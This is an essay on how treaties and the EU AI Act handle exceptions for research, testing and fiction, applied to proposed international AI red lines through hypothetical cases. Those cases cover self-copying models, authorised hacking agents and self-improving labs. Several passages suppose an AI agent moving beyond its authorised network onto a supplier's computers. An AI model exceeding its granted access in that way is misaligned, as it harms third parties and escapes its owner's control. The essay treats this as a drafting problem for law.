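The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of charities and activists, wanted a treaty with no exceptions, no reservations and no loopholes. At the final negotiations in Oslo in September 1997, the United States asked for an exception for the mines that protect South Korea. The other governments refused, and the United States stayed out. Article 1 of the Mine Ban Treaty commits members "never under any circumstances" to use, develop, produce, keep or transfer anti-personnel mines.

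Article 3 of the Mine Ban Treaty lets states keep or transfer some mines, "[n]otwithstanding the general obligations under Article 1", to develop ways of finding, clearing and destroying them and to train people to do so. For example, mines are needed to train detection dogs and test metal detectors. The number may not exceed "the minimum number absolutely necessary" for those purposes.

This treaty comes closest to a safety-testing clause of any on the Global Call's list, since it permits people to keep the dangerous object only in order to defeat it. The Beijing wording doesn't specify what the institute in Case B may do with a model that turns out to be over the line. Under a clause like Article 3, the institute could keep the model to improve its detection methods, but could not use it to run a help desk.

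The drafters did not specify the minimum. Delegates in Oslo spoke of hundreds or thousands of mines, not tens of thousands. *Landmine Monitor*, the campaign's yearly report, counted more than 200,000 retained mines in about 70 countries in the mid-2000s, and the total was still well over 100,000 in the early 2020s. A few countries, including Bangladesh, Sri Lanka and Finland, kept more than 10,000 each.

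The campaign mainly objects that many governments report the same number of retained mines year after year, although training deminers with live mines would use some up. Other governments have never explained what they plan to do with theirs. Dozens of members keep no live mines and manage with inert ones or without any. The members agreed on a fuller reporting form in 2005, but filling in its extra parts is voluntary, and no inspector checks the answers.

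Still, the abuse has been modest. Members have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines, so the retained ones are a fraction of one per cent of that number, and publishing the figures yearly has helped to shrink the retained stocks. States that wanted mines for war left the treaty instead of claiming that they needed them for training. Finland withdrew in January 2026, and its Baltic neighbours around the same time, because they feared a Russian attack. Retained mines may nevertheless be useful to a government that is considering withdrawal, because it keeps both the mines and the skill to use them. A retained AI model would be much more useful to such a government, because it would need only one copy.

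### Exemptions that other states must approve

In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, member countries agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans, and they later brought the deadlines forward. Production after a deadline is illegal unless the members jointly agree to an exemption.

A government seeking an "essential use" exemption nominates a particular product and quantity. A technical panel examines the request, and all the members decide at their annual meeting. The members' 1992 criteria require that the use be necessary for health or safety, or critical to the functioning of society, and that no acceptable alternative be available. The main beneficiaries were people with asthma, whose inhalers contained CFCs. The approved quantities fell as manufacturers developed substitutes, and the exemption ended in the 2010s.

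Laboratories have a general exemption, so chemists don't need international approval for each bottle of solvent. The members adopted conditions for the exemption in 1994. The substance must be very pure, which makes it too expensive for ordinary industry, and it must come in small containers (gas cylinders under three litres, for instance) labelled for laboratory use only. The members can also end the exemption for a use when chemists find another method, as they did in 1999 for some tests of oil in water and tar in road surfaces.

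Methyl bromide, a pesticide with its own "critical use" exemption, was the hard case. Rich countries were supposed to finish phasing it out in 2005, but that year the United States obtained permission for more than a third of its 1991 level, mostly for farmers growing strawberries and tomatoes. Approvals lasted only a year or so, and the people who wanted the exemption had to justify it again for each renewal. Within about twelve years the American requests had dwindled to nothing, although at first a well-organised industry seemed to have captured the exemption.

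The most serious violation of the CFC ban on record did not involve an exemption. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and others traced much of the increase to eastern China, where factories had been using it illegally to make foam. The scientists could detect and trace the emissions because the gas shows up in air samples thousands of kilometres away, but there is no comparable way to detect an illegal copy of an AI model.

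Under the ozone criteria, a panel would have to ask whether the agent in Case C's authorised break-in is necessary, given that human testers exist. It might approve the agent for hospitals and power grids that attackers already probe with AI, but refuse it for a shoe retailer. The bigger problem is that annual meetings would be too slow for a security company that gets a new model every few months, though they suit a chemical that industry has used for sixty years. A standing exemption with technical conditions, like the protocol's exemption for laboratories, would therefore be more practical to copy.

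### Peaceful nuclear explosions

Under Article II of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them "or other nuclear explosive devices". The last four words extend the ban to devices meant for peaceful uses, such as digging a harbour. The negotiators included such devices because they are physically bombs.

When the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, engineers still expected nuclear explosives to be useful for peaceful projects such as excavation. Article V therefore promised a share of the benefits to countries that gave up these explosives. The nuclear powers would carry out peaceful explosions for them at low cost and under international observation, while keeping control of the devices.

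Nobody ever used the arrangement. The United States conducted 27 test explosions in its Plowshare programme, some of them to release natural gas, and closed it in the 1970s because of fallout, cost and public opposition. The Soviet Union set off more than a hundred and stopped in 1988. India, which had refused to join the treaty, exploded a device in 1974 and called it peaceful. Few foreign governments believed it, and the test made peaceful nuclear explosions in general look like a cover for weapons. In 2000 the treaty's members agreed to interpret Article V in light of the nuclear test ban, which in practice ended the arrangement.

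So an exception can fall out of use without anyone repealing it. But supplying a service without handing over the device may prove more useful for AI than it did for digging canals with nuclear explosives. A government could forbid companies to hold the most capable hacking agents and let a licensed operator run tests for them on request, while keeping the model on its own computers. The company in Case C would get its list of weaknesses, but it would have to let an outsider into its network. Smaller countries would also depend on whoever held the models, a complaint that non-nuclear states have made about the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1970.

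The treaty's larger exemption covers nuclear energy, which Article IV calls an "inalienable right". Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that civilian programmes aren't used to make weapons, and the Global Call's organisers name the agency as a model for an AI verification body. The agency's record is mixed. The Arms Control Association's summary of the State Department's findings mentions Iran's growing stocks of enriched uranium and its failure to cooperate fully with the agency's investigations. Inspectors could document the problem in detail, which nobody can do for biological weapons, but they couldn't make Iran comply. Adding AI to the treaty would also be difficult. The Arms Control Association reports that negotiators cut every mention of AI from the draft conclusions of the 2026 review conference, which still failed to agree on a text.

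### Computer crime and the owner's permission

The Global Call's organisers don't list the cybercrime treaties among their precedents, although these treaties directly address the conduct in Case C. The oldest is the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001, which many countries outside Europe have joined. It requires states to criminalise certain acts and leaves states' own conduct to other law.

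Article 2 of the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime requires members to punish intentional access to a computer system "without right". The explanatory report says that access with the owner's authorisation, for instance to test or protect the system, is no crime. This condition is built into the offence, so the prosecutor has to prove that the accused lacked permission, and a tester doesn't have to prove a good purpose.

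Article 6 of the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime requires members to punish people who make or sell programs designed or adapted primarily for computer crime, if they intend the programs to be used that way. The negotiators knew that the same programs could also be used for legitimate security work, so they added a paragraph that rules out liability where the purpose is not to commit an offence, "such as for the authorised testing or protection of a computer system". Liability for tools therefore depends on their intended purpose, whereas liability for break-ins depends on whether the person had permission.

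The UN General Assembly adopted a second treaty, the United Nations Convention against Cybercrime, in December 2024. It opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025 and needs forty ratifications to take effect. Russia proposed it, and many human rights groups opposed it because of its broad powers to share evidence across borders. Like the first treaty, it covers access "without right" (Article 7), and it protects authorised testing in nearly the same words (Article 11).

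Security researchers wanted more, and during the negotiations they asked for a clear exemption for good-faith research. People who look for flaws in a company's website without asking first, and then report them, strictly speaking have no right of access, however good their motives. The researchers got a passage in the article on prevention that encourages states to recognise their contribution, within the limits of national law, but does not protect them from prosecution. States evidently preferred to require the owner's signed permission rather than assess the hacker's motives.

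#### Case C under the two conventions

The company in Case C is safe under both treaties as long as its agent stays inside the company's own network. The company owns the system and approved the test in writing, so the access isn't "without right". The firm that sells the agent is probably safe too, if it built the product for testing and sells it to customers who prove they own the systems they test. The World Economic Forum list leads to the same result, but the Beijing line on cyberattacks from the International Dialogues on AI Safety makes no exception for permission.

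Permission from one party may not be enough to authorise a test. Much of a company's network runs on computers owned by a cloud provider, so the company may also need the provider's permission. In September 2019, two testers from the security firm Coalfire broke into a county courthouse in Iowa at night under a written contract with the state's court administration. The sheriff arrested them because he believed that the building belonged to the county and that the state had no authority to permit a break-in. Prosecutors dropped the charges months later.

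The treaties work poorly when the agent moves on to a supplier's computers. That access is without right, but both conventions punish only intentional acts, and the company's staff may not have intended it or even noticed. The agent is not a person and can't commit a crime, so nobody may be guilty unless a national law also punishes recklessness. The drafters of 2001 had only human testers in mind, who would know what they were doing if they entered the supplier's network. A treaty on AI agents would need a separate duty to keep an authorised agent within its limits, with liability for whoever failed to do so.

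Permission also has a limit in principle. It works for break-ins because the person who consents is the one who would suffer the damage. A laboratory owner cannot give that kind of consent for a pathogen or model that might escape, because the people at risk are mostly elsewhere and have not been asked. The Beijing condition of "explicit human approval" has this weakness, since any human seems to qualify. In Case D, the approval comes from staff of the company that stands to profit from the new model.

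### Which devices have resisted abuse

| Device | Example | Who checks | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose test, no fixed amounts | Germs and toxins | Nobody with a right to inspect | Secret Soviet programme for about twenty years; disputes over American projects and Ukrainian laboratories never settled |
| Purpose test, quantity caps and declared sites | Schedule 1 chemicals | International inspectors | Serious accusations concern undeclared programmes |
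| "Minimum number", no figure | Mines for training | Campaigners, using published reports | Some states keep thousands for no clear reason; total has fallen |
| Approval by other states, for a set amount and time | Essential uses of ozone-depleting chemicals | A technical panel and all members | Large early requests for methyl bromide, later none |
| Service without possession | Peaceful nuclear explosions | International observers, in theory | Never used |
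| Owner's permission | Access to computers | The owner, then the courts | Works for the owner's own systems; disputes over who the owner is |

Comparing the biological and chemical treaties doesn't isolate the effect of how their exemptions were worded. The Soviet Union would have cheated on any biological treaty without inspections, however its exemption was worded. Nerve gas had lost much of its military appeal by the 1990s, so states had less reason to break the chemical rules. Inspectors can also only vouch for the places they visit.

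An exception based on purpose appears much weaker on its own than when combined with other limits. Defensive and offensive work on biological agents look alike from outside, so a government accused of offensive work can always claim that its work is defensive. The Chemical Weapons Convention kept the purpose test but added limits on quantity and location and a deadline for reporting, so a false claim would leave evidence. Mines are easy to count, but the Mine Ban Treaty allowed states to keep a "minimum" number rather than a fixed one, which led to stockpiles that nobody could explain.

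An exception based on the owner's permission needs no international body, and courts have decades of practice with it, so it is the obvious one to borrow for Case C, along with a rule for agents that exceed their permission. In Cases B and D it would let laboratories authorise themselves, so the chemical rules are a better starting point. Adapted to AI, they would require a declared and isolated site, named models, a fixed period for keeping those models, and logs that an outsider can read. Diplomats would have to drop the cap in tonnes or replace it with control over where a model's files may go. Such control is untested at the scale of a treaty, and it would have to work nearly every time.

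## Bans that state no exceptions

The negotiators of the chemical weapons and landmine treaties specified what their bans did not cover. Several other bans state no exceptions, for different reasons. The governments that outlawed torture thought no purpose could justify it. Those that outlawed nuclear tests wanted exceptions but couldn't agree on them. Those that debated human cloning used an ambiguous phrase because they disagreed about research. The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines cite the cloning text as a precedent, along with the 2017 treaty that prohibits nuclear weapons.

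### Torture and experiments without consent

The United Nations' *Convention against Torture*, in force since 1987, explicitly rules out exceptions. Under Article 2(2), "no exceptional circumstances whatsoever" can justify torture, and the article names war and public emergency as examples. The UN committee that monitors the convention calls the ban "absolute and nonderogable" in a comment reproduced by Atlas of Torture, an online legal database. "Nonderogable" means that a government may not suspend the rule in an emergency, whereas it may suspend freedom of assembly.

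Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights (1950) forbids torture and inhuman or degrading treatment in a single sentence with no exceptions. The Convention's articles on privacy, expression and assembly each list grounds for limiting the right, such as national security. The European Court of Human Rights inferred from this contrast, and from a separate rule against suspending Article 3, that the omission was deliberate.

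Governments have tried to read an exception into Article 3, which states none. In *Chahal v. United Kingdom* (1996), Britain wanted to deport a Sikh activist to India as a security threat. It argued that Article 3 contained an implied limitation that let a state expel a dangerous person even if he might be mistreated abroad. Twelve judges rejected the argument and seven accepted some balancing. Britain intervened in *Saadi v. Italy* (2008) to propose that courts weigh the danger a deportee posed against the risk he faced. All seventeen judges refused, reasoning that the two can't be weighed against each other because a man's being dangerous does not make his torture less likely.

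*Gäfgen v. Germany* (2010) was the hardest test. Frankfurt police had arrested a man for kidnapping an eleven-year-old boy, whom they hoped to find alive. On a senior officer's orders, a detective threatened the suspect with severe pain, and he soon revealed the location of the boy, who was already dead. The court held that the threat was inhuman treatment, which Article 3 forbids whatever the officers' motives. But it didn't call the threat torture, and it found the kidnapper's trial fair because his conviction rested on a new confession in court. German judges had convicted the two officers and given them suspended fines, which the European court thought too lenient. An absolute ban therefore means that no one can be authorised to break it, but courts can still show some leniency when sentencing those who do.

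In 1999, Israel's Supreme Court ruled that the security service had no authority to use physical pressure in interrogations, but accepted that an individual interrogator might escape conviction by pleading necessity. Critics regard this plea as effectively an exception to the ban.

#### Disputes over the definition

A government that can't justify torture can still argue that its actions are not torture. The convention's definition of torture covers only "severe" pain or suffering. In 1978 the European court held that five British interrogation techniques used in Northern Ireland, including hooding and sleep deprivation, were inhuman and degrading but not torture. In 2002 lawyers at the US Justice Department advised that physical pain counted as torture only if it was as intense as the pain of organ failure or death. The department withdrew that opinion in 2004, after it became public.

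The same lawyers cited a training programme in which the American military had long waterboarded some of its own personnel to prepare them for capture. Very few had suffered lasting harm, but the trainees knew that the exercise would stop. Nobody had thought the training needed an exception to the torture ban, yet the lawyers used it as evidence for a looser reading of the ban. An AI developer could use tests the same way, by citing an agent's harmless behaviour on an isolated network to argue that releasing it would not breach a ban.

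A second dispute is over a condition built into Article 1, which excludes pain that arises only from "lawful sanctions". Some governments have used this to defend flogging and amputation. UN experts answer that a punishment must be lawful under international law as well as national law. Saudi Arabia argued in 2002 that the committee had no jurisdiction over punishments under Islamic law. The Global Call's phrase "without explicit human authorization" is open to the same dispute, because it doesn't specify whose law determines who may authorise.

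A ban can include a condition and still be absolute. The ban on medical experiments without consent is an example. Article 7 of the 1966 Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which governments may not suspend, forbids torture and also forbids experiments on people "without free consent". The rule on experiments goes back to the trial of Nazi doctors at Nuremberg. Ordinary clinical trials need no exception because the people who bear the risk consent to it, just as a network owner can permit a break-in.

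Article 7's weak point is that it makes no exception for patients who can't consent. Many countries let parents or relatives decide for small children and unconscious adults. Since 1996 American regulators have allowed some emergency research without anyone's consent, if the patient's life is in danger and existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory. Read literally, Article 7 forbids this. Governments have tolerated such research because doctors could not otherwise learn how to treat cardiac arrest. The argument for letting a safety institute test self-copying in Case B is similar.

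### The nuclear test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 commits each member "not to carry out any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". The treaty text, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996), does not define an explosion. President Bill Clinton nevertheless called the ban "an absolute prohibition" in his message to the Senate, and the State Department added that it covered explosions "however small". Both statements appear in the U.S. Senate's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* (1997).

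#### Why the term has no definition

Rebecca Johnson, a campaigner who reported on the talks from Geneva, gives the fullest account of the drafting in *Unfinished Business* (2009). She writes that Britain, France, Russia and the United States initially avoided a definition because ambiguity would let them continue small tests for "safety and reliability". China, which had less advanced laboratories, asked for a precise text without loopholes. In its analysis of the treaty, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article I*, the American government describes a technical definition as unnecessary and probably problematic.

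The five nuclear powers negotiated in private over a list of "activities not prohibited". They wanted very different limits, which Johnson reports as equivalents of TNT:

| Government | Largest release it wanted to permit |
|---|---|
| United States | 1.8 kg |
| Britain | About 45 kg |
| Russia | 10 tonnes |
| France | 100–300 tonnes |
| China | Perhaps 500 tonnes, if the others insisted on a limit |

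The American figure came from a safety standard. A warhead counts as safe if a blow at one point, such as a bullet strike, has less than a one-in-a-million chance of releasing nuclear energy equivalent to more than 1.8 kg of TNT. American officials called the figure a margin for error and denied it was a threshold.

Governments also proposed exceptions based on purpose. Britain wanted to allow safety tests in "exceptional circumstances", and France suggested one test every five or ten years. Both dropped their proposals shortly before the 1995 conference on extending the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China pressed much longer for an exception for peaceful nuclear explosions and obtained a clause that lets a future conference consider them. Any change would need consensus and then ratification, and Johnson calls the clause purely symbolic.

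In the summer of 1995 France announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and protests followed around the world. On 10 August it endorsed a complete ban, and Clinton did the same a day later. According to the Acronym Institute, China had refused to accept the American definition of zero as a yield of four pounds (about 1.8 kg), which left a choice between true zero and a much higher limit. Johnson gives the protests more credit for the outcome than the French tests themselves. The five powers ended up with a stricter ban than any of the four thresholds they had started from because they couldn't agree on a limit above zero.

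#### Experiments that continue

Article I does not contain the phrase "zero yield". The Arms Control Association traces the zero-yield understanding to the negotiating record, which is only a supplementary source under the rules of treaty interpretation. American officials apply a physical standard. *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2020), a briefing for Congress, describes it as a ban on tests that produce a "self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction", in which each round of splitting atoms sets off a larger one.

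The standard permits many kinds of work at weapons laboratories, including computer modelling of explosions, pulsed reactor runs and subcritical experiments. Subcritical experiments use conventional explosives to compress plutonium without producing a self-sustaining chain reaction. The American analysis describes its list of permitted work as illustrative.

In laser fusion, scientists fire lasers at a pellet a few millimetres across until its atoms fuse. In 2025 the National Ignition Facility in California reported a release of 8.6 megajoules, equal to about two kilograms of TNT and slightly more than the limit the United States had proposed in 1994. The United States does not count this as an explosion, relying on a statement it made in 1975 that covered energy releases "non-destructively contained within a suitable vessel". A government defending Case B would want a similar declaration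 for AI, stating that a copy made inside a sealed network does not count as replication under the ban.

Other governments tried to close these gaps. Indonesia wanted to ban simulations, Iran wanted to shut the test sites, and Germany and Sweden proposed banning test preparations. The ban on preparations failed because opponents, including Russia, France and Australia, thought preparations were too hard to define and too costly to verify. The United States also wanted to be able to resume testing if it left the treaty. Drafters who want to ban the "development" of dangerous AI face the same difficulty, because early work on a forbidden model can look much like work on a permitted one.

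#### The disputes of 2025 and 2026

The test ban is not in force because nine of the 44 named countries that must ratify it have not, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified it, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. International inspectors will have no right to visit suspected sites until the treaty takes effect. Even then, according to Clinton's message, each member will judge compliance for itself.

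In 2019 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia had "probably" carried out extremely small nuclear tests, but offered no public evidence. In October 2025 President Trump suggested that the United States should test "on an equal basis" with other countries. An Arms Control Association policy paper that year urged governments to bring the treaty into force and to resist any state's move to resume testing. Trump has since accused both Russia and China of testing, which they deny.

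By September 2026 American officials were quietly discussing the matter with their Chinese counterparts in Geneva, New York and Casablanca. *WSJ* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant relaying a Wall Street Journal report, says the Americans suspect very small tests at China's Lop Nor site and propose installing radiation and seismic sensors. The international monitoring network can detect an explosion of about 500 tonnes. Tests near the limits the Americans and British wanted in 1994 would be thousands of times smaller, so a state could probably cheat at that scale without being caught, and a state that had not cheated would find that hard to prove.

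Governments have found ways to practise detecting nuclear tests without breaking the ban on them. On 30 September the United States set off conventional explosives underground to get better at recognising small nuclear blasts, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). In Namibia, about 250 experts from more than 60 countries rehearsed an inspection at a site where colleagues had planted false evidence but used no nuclear material. Robert Floyd, head of the test-ban treaty's organisation, described the exercise to Elena Chernenko in *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*. Some AI tests could also use substitutes. Evaluators can test each step of self-copying separately without letting a model complete the sequence, though they would then learn less about whether it could.

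Still, the nuclear test ban has worked well for a treaty that isn't in force. Countries have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear test explosions since 1945 but fewer than a dozen in the past three decades, by Floyd's count. Most recent disputes are about possible explosions too small to confirm.

### The prohibition of nuclear weapons

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted in 2017 and in force since 2021, is the clearest example on the Global Call's list of a ban without exceptions. Its members promise "never under any circumstances" to develop, test, produce, possess or use nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices. They may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, but no clause lets anyone keep a warhead for research or training.

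The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons allows one transition. Under Article 4, a nuclear-armed state may join before it has disarmed if it takes its weapons out of service at once and destroys them by an agreed deadline. The members later set the maximum at ten years. The Beijing list has no such transition for a model found to be over a red line.

No nuclear-armed state has used Article 4. In 2017, 122 countries voted for the treaty, the Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained. The nuclear powers stayed away from the negotiations, as did every NATO member except the Netherlands. Japan, South Korea and Australia have not joined the treaty either. Kommersant's *Чего с них ДЗЯть-то* (2026) counts 75 members and 26 signatories that have not ratified. None of the nine nuclear powers planned to attend the treaty's first review conference, which opened in New York on 30 November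 2026.

According to Kommersant, none of those 101 countries is violating the ban. But none of them had nuclear weapons when they joined, so their compliance proves little. The treaty's scientific advisers estimate that the world has about 12,200 nuclear warheads. They expect an increase, or consider one possible, in every nuclear-armed state except Israel.

Even this text, which states no exceptions, left room for disagreement. The negotiators could not agree on whether to forbid the transit of other countries' weapons through ports and airspace, so they left transit out. Some delegations, but not all, maintained that the rule that members may not "assist" anyone in a prohibited activity covers transit anyway.

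The treaty shows what could happen if a coalition of willing states adopted AI red lines with no exceptions. Countries without frontier laboratories could sign without giving up much, while the United States and China stayed out and kept building the models the red lines cover. An exception for testing would not necessarily bring those two in. The nuclear powers stayed out of the treaty mainly because they wanted to keep their weapons, and the lack of a research clause was a minor objection.

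### The declaration on human cloning

In 2001 France and Germany proposed a treaty against reproductive cloning, the creation of a baby who is a genetic copy of another person. Almost every government supported that aim. The United States, Costa Rica and others wanted the treaty to also forbid research cloning, in which scientists create an embryo for its stem cells and do not implant it. Britain, Belgium and China wanted each country to decide for itself whether to allow research cloning. In November 2003 a UN committee voted by 80 to 79 to postpone the discussion, and a year later the negotiators gave up on a treaty.

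States settled for the non-binding UN Declaration on Human Cloning. Its central paragraph calls on them to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". If "inasmuch as" means "because", the paragraph covers all cloning, including cloning for research. If it means "to the extent that", the paragraph covers only the forms that are incompatible with dignity and the protection of life, and each government may decide which those are.

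The General Assembly adopted the UN Declaration on Human Cloning on 8 March 2005 with the votes of 84 of the UN's 191 members, while 34 voted against and 37 abstained. Britain voted against and said its stem cell research would continue. Two months later, licensed scientists at Newcastle University reported that they had cloned a human embryo. The United States had voted in favour, but Congress never passed a general ban, and in 2013 researchers in Oregon obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos.

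The Global Call's organisers credit the declaration with "a crucial global norm" against the potential harms of reproductive cloning. Dozens of countries have written that norm into law, but governments had agreed on it before they started to negotiate. They could have had a treaty against reproductive cloning if they had not tried to settle research at the same time. On research, the declaration changed very little. An AI text that forbade self-improvement "inasmuch as it threatens human control" would probably change just as little, since every laboratory in Case D could claim that its own work does not threaten human control.

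### Strictness, definitions or private readings

Bans that state no exceptions have led to all three outcomes, sometimes under the same text. The European court could read the ban strictly because it had jurisdiction over the governments that wanted an exception. Members of the Convention against Torture argued over definitions, and governments could ignore the committee's criticism more easily than a court judgment. On cloning, there was no court or agreed meaning, and each state followed its own reading. The nuclear powers agreed in 1995 on a strict meaning for the test ban, but nobody can check whether they apply it to the smallest experiments.

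The nuclear weapons treaty fits none of these well, because the states that would have argued for exceptions never joined.

Four or five texts are too few for a firm rule, and torture differs from the others in a way that matters more than drafting. Almost nobody outside a government accused of it defends torture in principle. Nuclear tests, cloned embryos and hacking agents all have some use that reasonable people defend, and a flat ban then puts pressure on the definition from the start. The proposed AI red lines divide along the same lines:

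| Red line | Is there a legitimate instance? | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| AI control of nuclear launches | No; a war game launches nothing | Torture |
| Manipulating whole populations | No | Torture |
| Child sexual abuse material | No as a use, though testing a safeguard may produce some | Torture, with a testing problem |
| Mass surveillance | Disputed; governments may call theirs lawful policing | "Lawful sanctions" |
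| Posing as a human | Yes, when the user knows and agrees | Medical experiments |
| Cyberattacks | Yes, on the owner's system with permission | Medical experiments |
| Help with weapons of mass destruction | Yes, in defence and safety testing | Nuclear testing |
| Self-copying | Yes, in isolated tests | Nuclear testing |
| Self-improvement | Disputed; depends on supervision | Cloning |

For red lines on conduct that resembles torture, the campaign's phrase "under any circumstances" is appropriate, and drafters should focus on a definition that governments can't narrow. For impersonation and cyberattacks, consent can separate most permitted uses from prohibited ones, as it does in medicine. The red lines on self-copying and weapons need an agreed definition of a contained test. The nuclear powers managed without one because they already knew how to design bombs and could maintain them with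 lasers and computers. AI evaluators have no comparable substitute for running the model.

Fiction causes less trouble than testing under most of these bans. Novelists and film-makers have never needed an exception to the torture convention, because an actor screaming on set is not in severe pain. Similarly, a chatbot that plays a torturer or a rogue AI does not do what the ban prohibits. This argument fails when the output itself does the harm. A working recipe for nerve gas is just as dangerous when a character in a novel recites it, and a realistic image of child abuse is prohibited whatever story surrounds it.

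## AI laws and a draft treaty that address research, testing and fiction

A red-line statement can leave hard cases to future diplomats, but legislators have less freedom to do so because companies and courts must apply a law from the day it takes effect. The European Union's AI Act bans some practices and has separate provisions for research, testing and works of fiction. Britain has created a power to license people to test whether AI models can produce images of child abuse. Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to halt the development of AI more capable than humans, have drafted a treaty that would restrict research itself.

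### Research and testing under the EU AI Act

The AI Act came into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Article 5 contains its outright bans, which include social scoring, harmful manipulation, collecting facial images indiscriminately to build recognition databases, and inferring people's political opinions from biometric data. A company that breaks them risks a fine of up to €35 million, or 7% of its worldwide turnover if that is higher.

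Article 5 has no exception for research. The research exemptions are in Article 2, which sets the scope of the whole Act, so a project that qualifies for one of them is outside Article 5 as well. Four provisions matter most to researchers:

| Provision | What it allows | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Article 2(6) | Systems and models "specifically developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research" | Mixed purposes; release to the public |
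| Article 2(8) | Any research, testing or development before release | Release, first in-house use, or testing in real-world conditions |
| Article 60 | Trials of high-risk systems on real people, under a registered plan | Practices that Article 5 bans |
| Article 2(12) | Free and open-source systems | High-risk systems; anything under Article 5 or Article 50 |

The research exception in Article 2(6) of the AI Act is stricter than the one in the whaling convention. Japan's whaling permits had to be "for purposes of" research, whereas the AI Act requires research to be the only purpose, so a laboratory that also hopes to sell its system doesn't qualify. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the article as it stands after this year's amendments.

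Article 2(8) is more useful to companies because it covers commercial development and doesn't require a scientific aim. Its second sentence, included in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026), requires such work to comply with other EU law. A laboratory is therefore exempt from the AI Act during testing but must still follow, for example, data protection rules.

Both exemptions can end sooner than a researcher might expect. Wernick and Meding (2026) point out in *Position*, a machine-learning conference paper, that a system can be "on the market" even if nobody pays for it. Conferences encourage scientists to publish their code and models, and uploading a model to a public website may count as release. The Act's definition of release requires a commercial activity, and one objection is that a university's upload isn't one. Wernick and Meding answer that "commercial" must have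 a broad meaning because the Act also protects fundamental rights and applies to public bodies. That is plausible for a large research centre but less so for a doctoral student who uploads one model, since EU product rules generally disregard occasional supplies by charities and hobbyists. Wernick and Meding also think regulators are unlikely to prioritise research organisations.

A company's own first use of a system for its intended purpose also ends the Article 2(8) exemption. In Case D, the laboratory's current model writes code and runs experiments for its successor every day, so it appears to be in service even if no customer has access to it. The successor stays within the exemption until the laboratory releases it or puts it into service.

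### Whether the exemptions reach banned practices

In its February 2025 guidelines on the banned practices, the European Commission said developers may experiment before release with techniques that would count as manipulation under Article 5 if used in a consumer product. The Commission reasoned that early research helps make systems safe. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

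Wernick and Meding argue for a narrower reading of the scientific exemption. By banning some practices outright, legislators put health, safety and fundamental rights ahead of innovation. Wernick and Meding infer that a researcher who relies on Article 2(6) for a banned system must show that it was built specifically for science. They conclude that the Act leaves "a very narrow leeway" for work on such systems.

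The wording gives little support to a special test for banned systems, because Article 2(6) exempts a project from the whole Act. But even the ordinary test oddly gives people who investigate an illegal product less protection than people who build a new one. A team that builds its own social-scoring system for an experiment can use the exemption, because it developed the system for science. The exemption doesn't cover a team that buys a commercial system to find out whom it discriminates against, because the seller developed it for profit. Article 2(8) doesn't help that team either, since the product is already on sale.

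The definitions in Article 5 soften this, because several of the bans cover only particular settings or effects, such as recognising employees' emotions at work or manipulation that is likely to cause significant harm. A scientist who runs an emotion-recognition product on recordings of actors would fall under neither ban. The ban on building facial databases has no such limit, so a team that repeated the collection with a commercial tool in order to study it would be doing what Article 5 forbids.

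Article 60 of the EU AI Act allows companies to test high-risk systems on people outside the laboratory if they meet conditions such as consent, but the bans in Article 5 still apply, so a company may not run a field trial of a banned practice. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, argues in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that this year's amendments weakened or complicated the safeguards on real-world testing, so the limits on permitted trials may now be looser.

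Researchers may get more guidance, though not necessarily on banned systems. The European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* reports that stakeholders want to know how both research exemptions work in practice, especially in pre-clinical research and product development, neither of which has much to do with those systems.

Article 5 doesn't ban self-copying, hacking ability or self-improvement, so the issue hardly arises in Cases B, C and D. Article 55 requires companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing (red teaming). EU legislators avoided the conflict in the Beijing statement by requiring the tests without banning the capabilities.

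### Disclosure and the novelist's chatbot

Article 50 of the AI Act addresses the same problem as the Global Call's example on human impersonation, but it requires disclosure instead of imposing a ban. A company that provides a chatbot must design it so that people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious from the context to a reasonably observant person. Unlike the Global Call's example, the article exempts systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime. Police could therefore use a chatbot that poses as a teenager to catch an abuser, subject to safeguards.

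The article's provision for fiction concerns deepfakes, which the Act defines as realistic but false images, audio or video of existing people, places or events. Anyone who publishes one professionally must normally disclose that it is artificial. If it belongs to an evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work, the publisher must still disclose that the work contains such material, but only in a way that doesn't spoil the audience's enjoyment. A line in a film's credits could be enough.

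The novelist in Case A doesn't need that provision, and it wouldn't cover her conversation because text isn't a deepfake. A notice in the program is enough, as in the Global Call's example, whatever the character says afterwards. The provider may not need even the notice if the context makes it obvious that she is questioning a chatbot.

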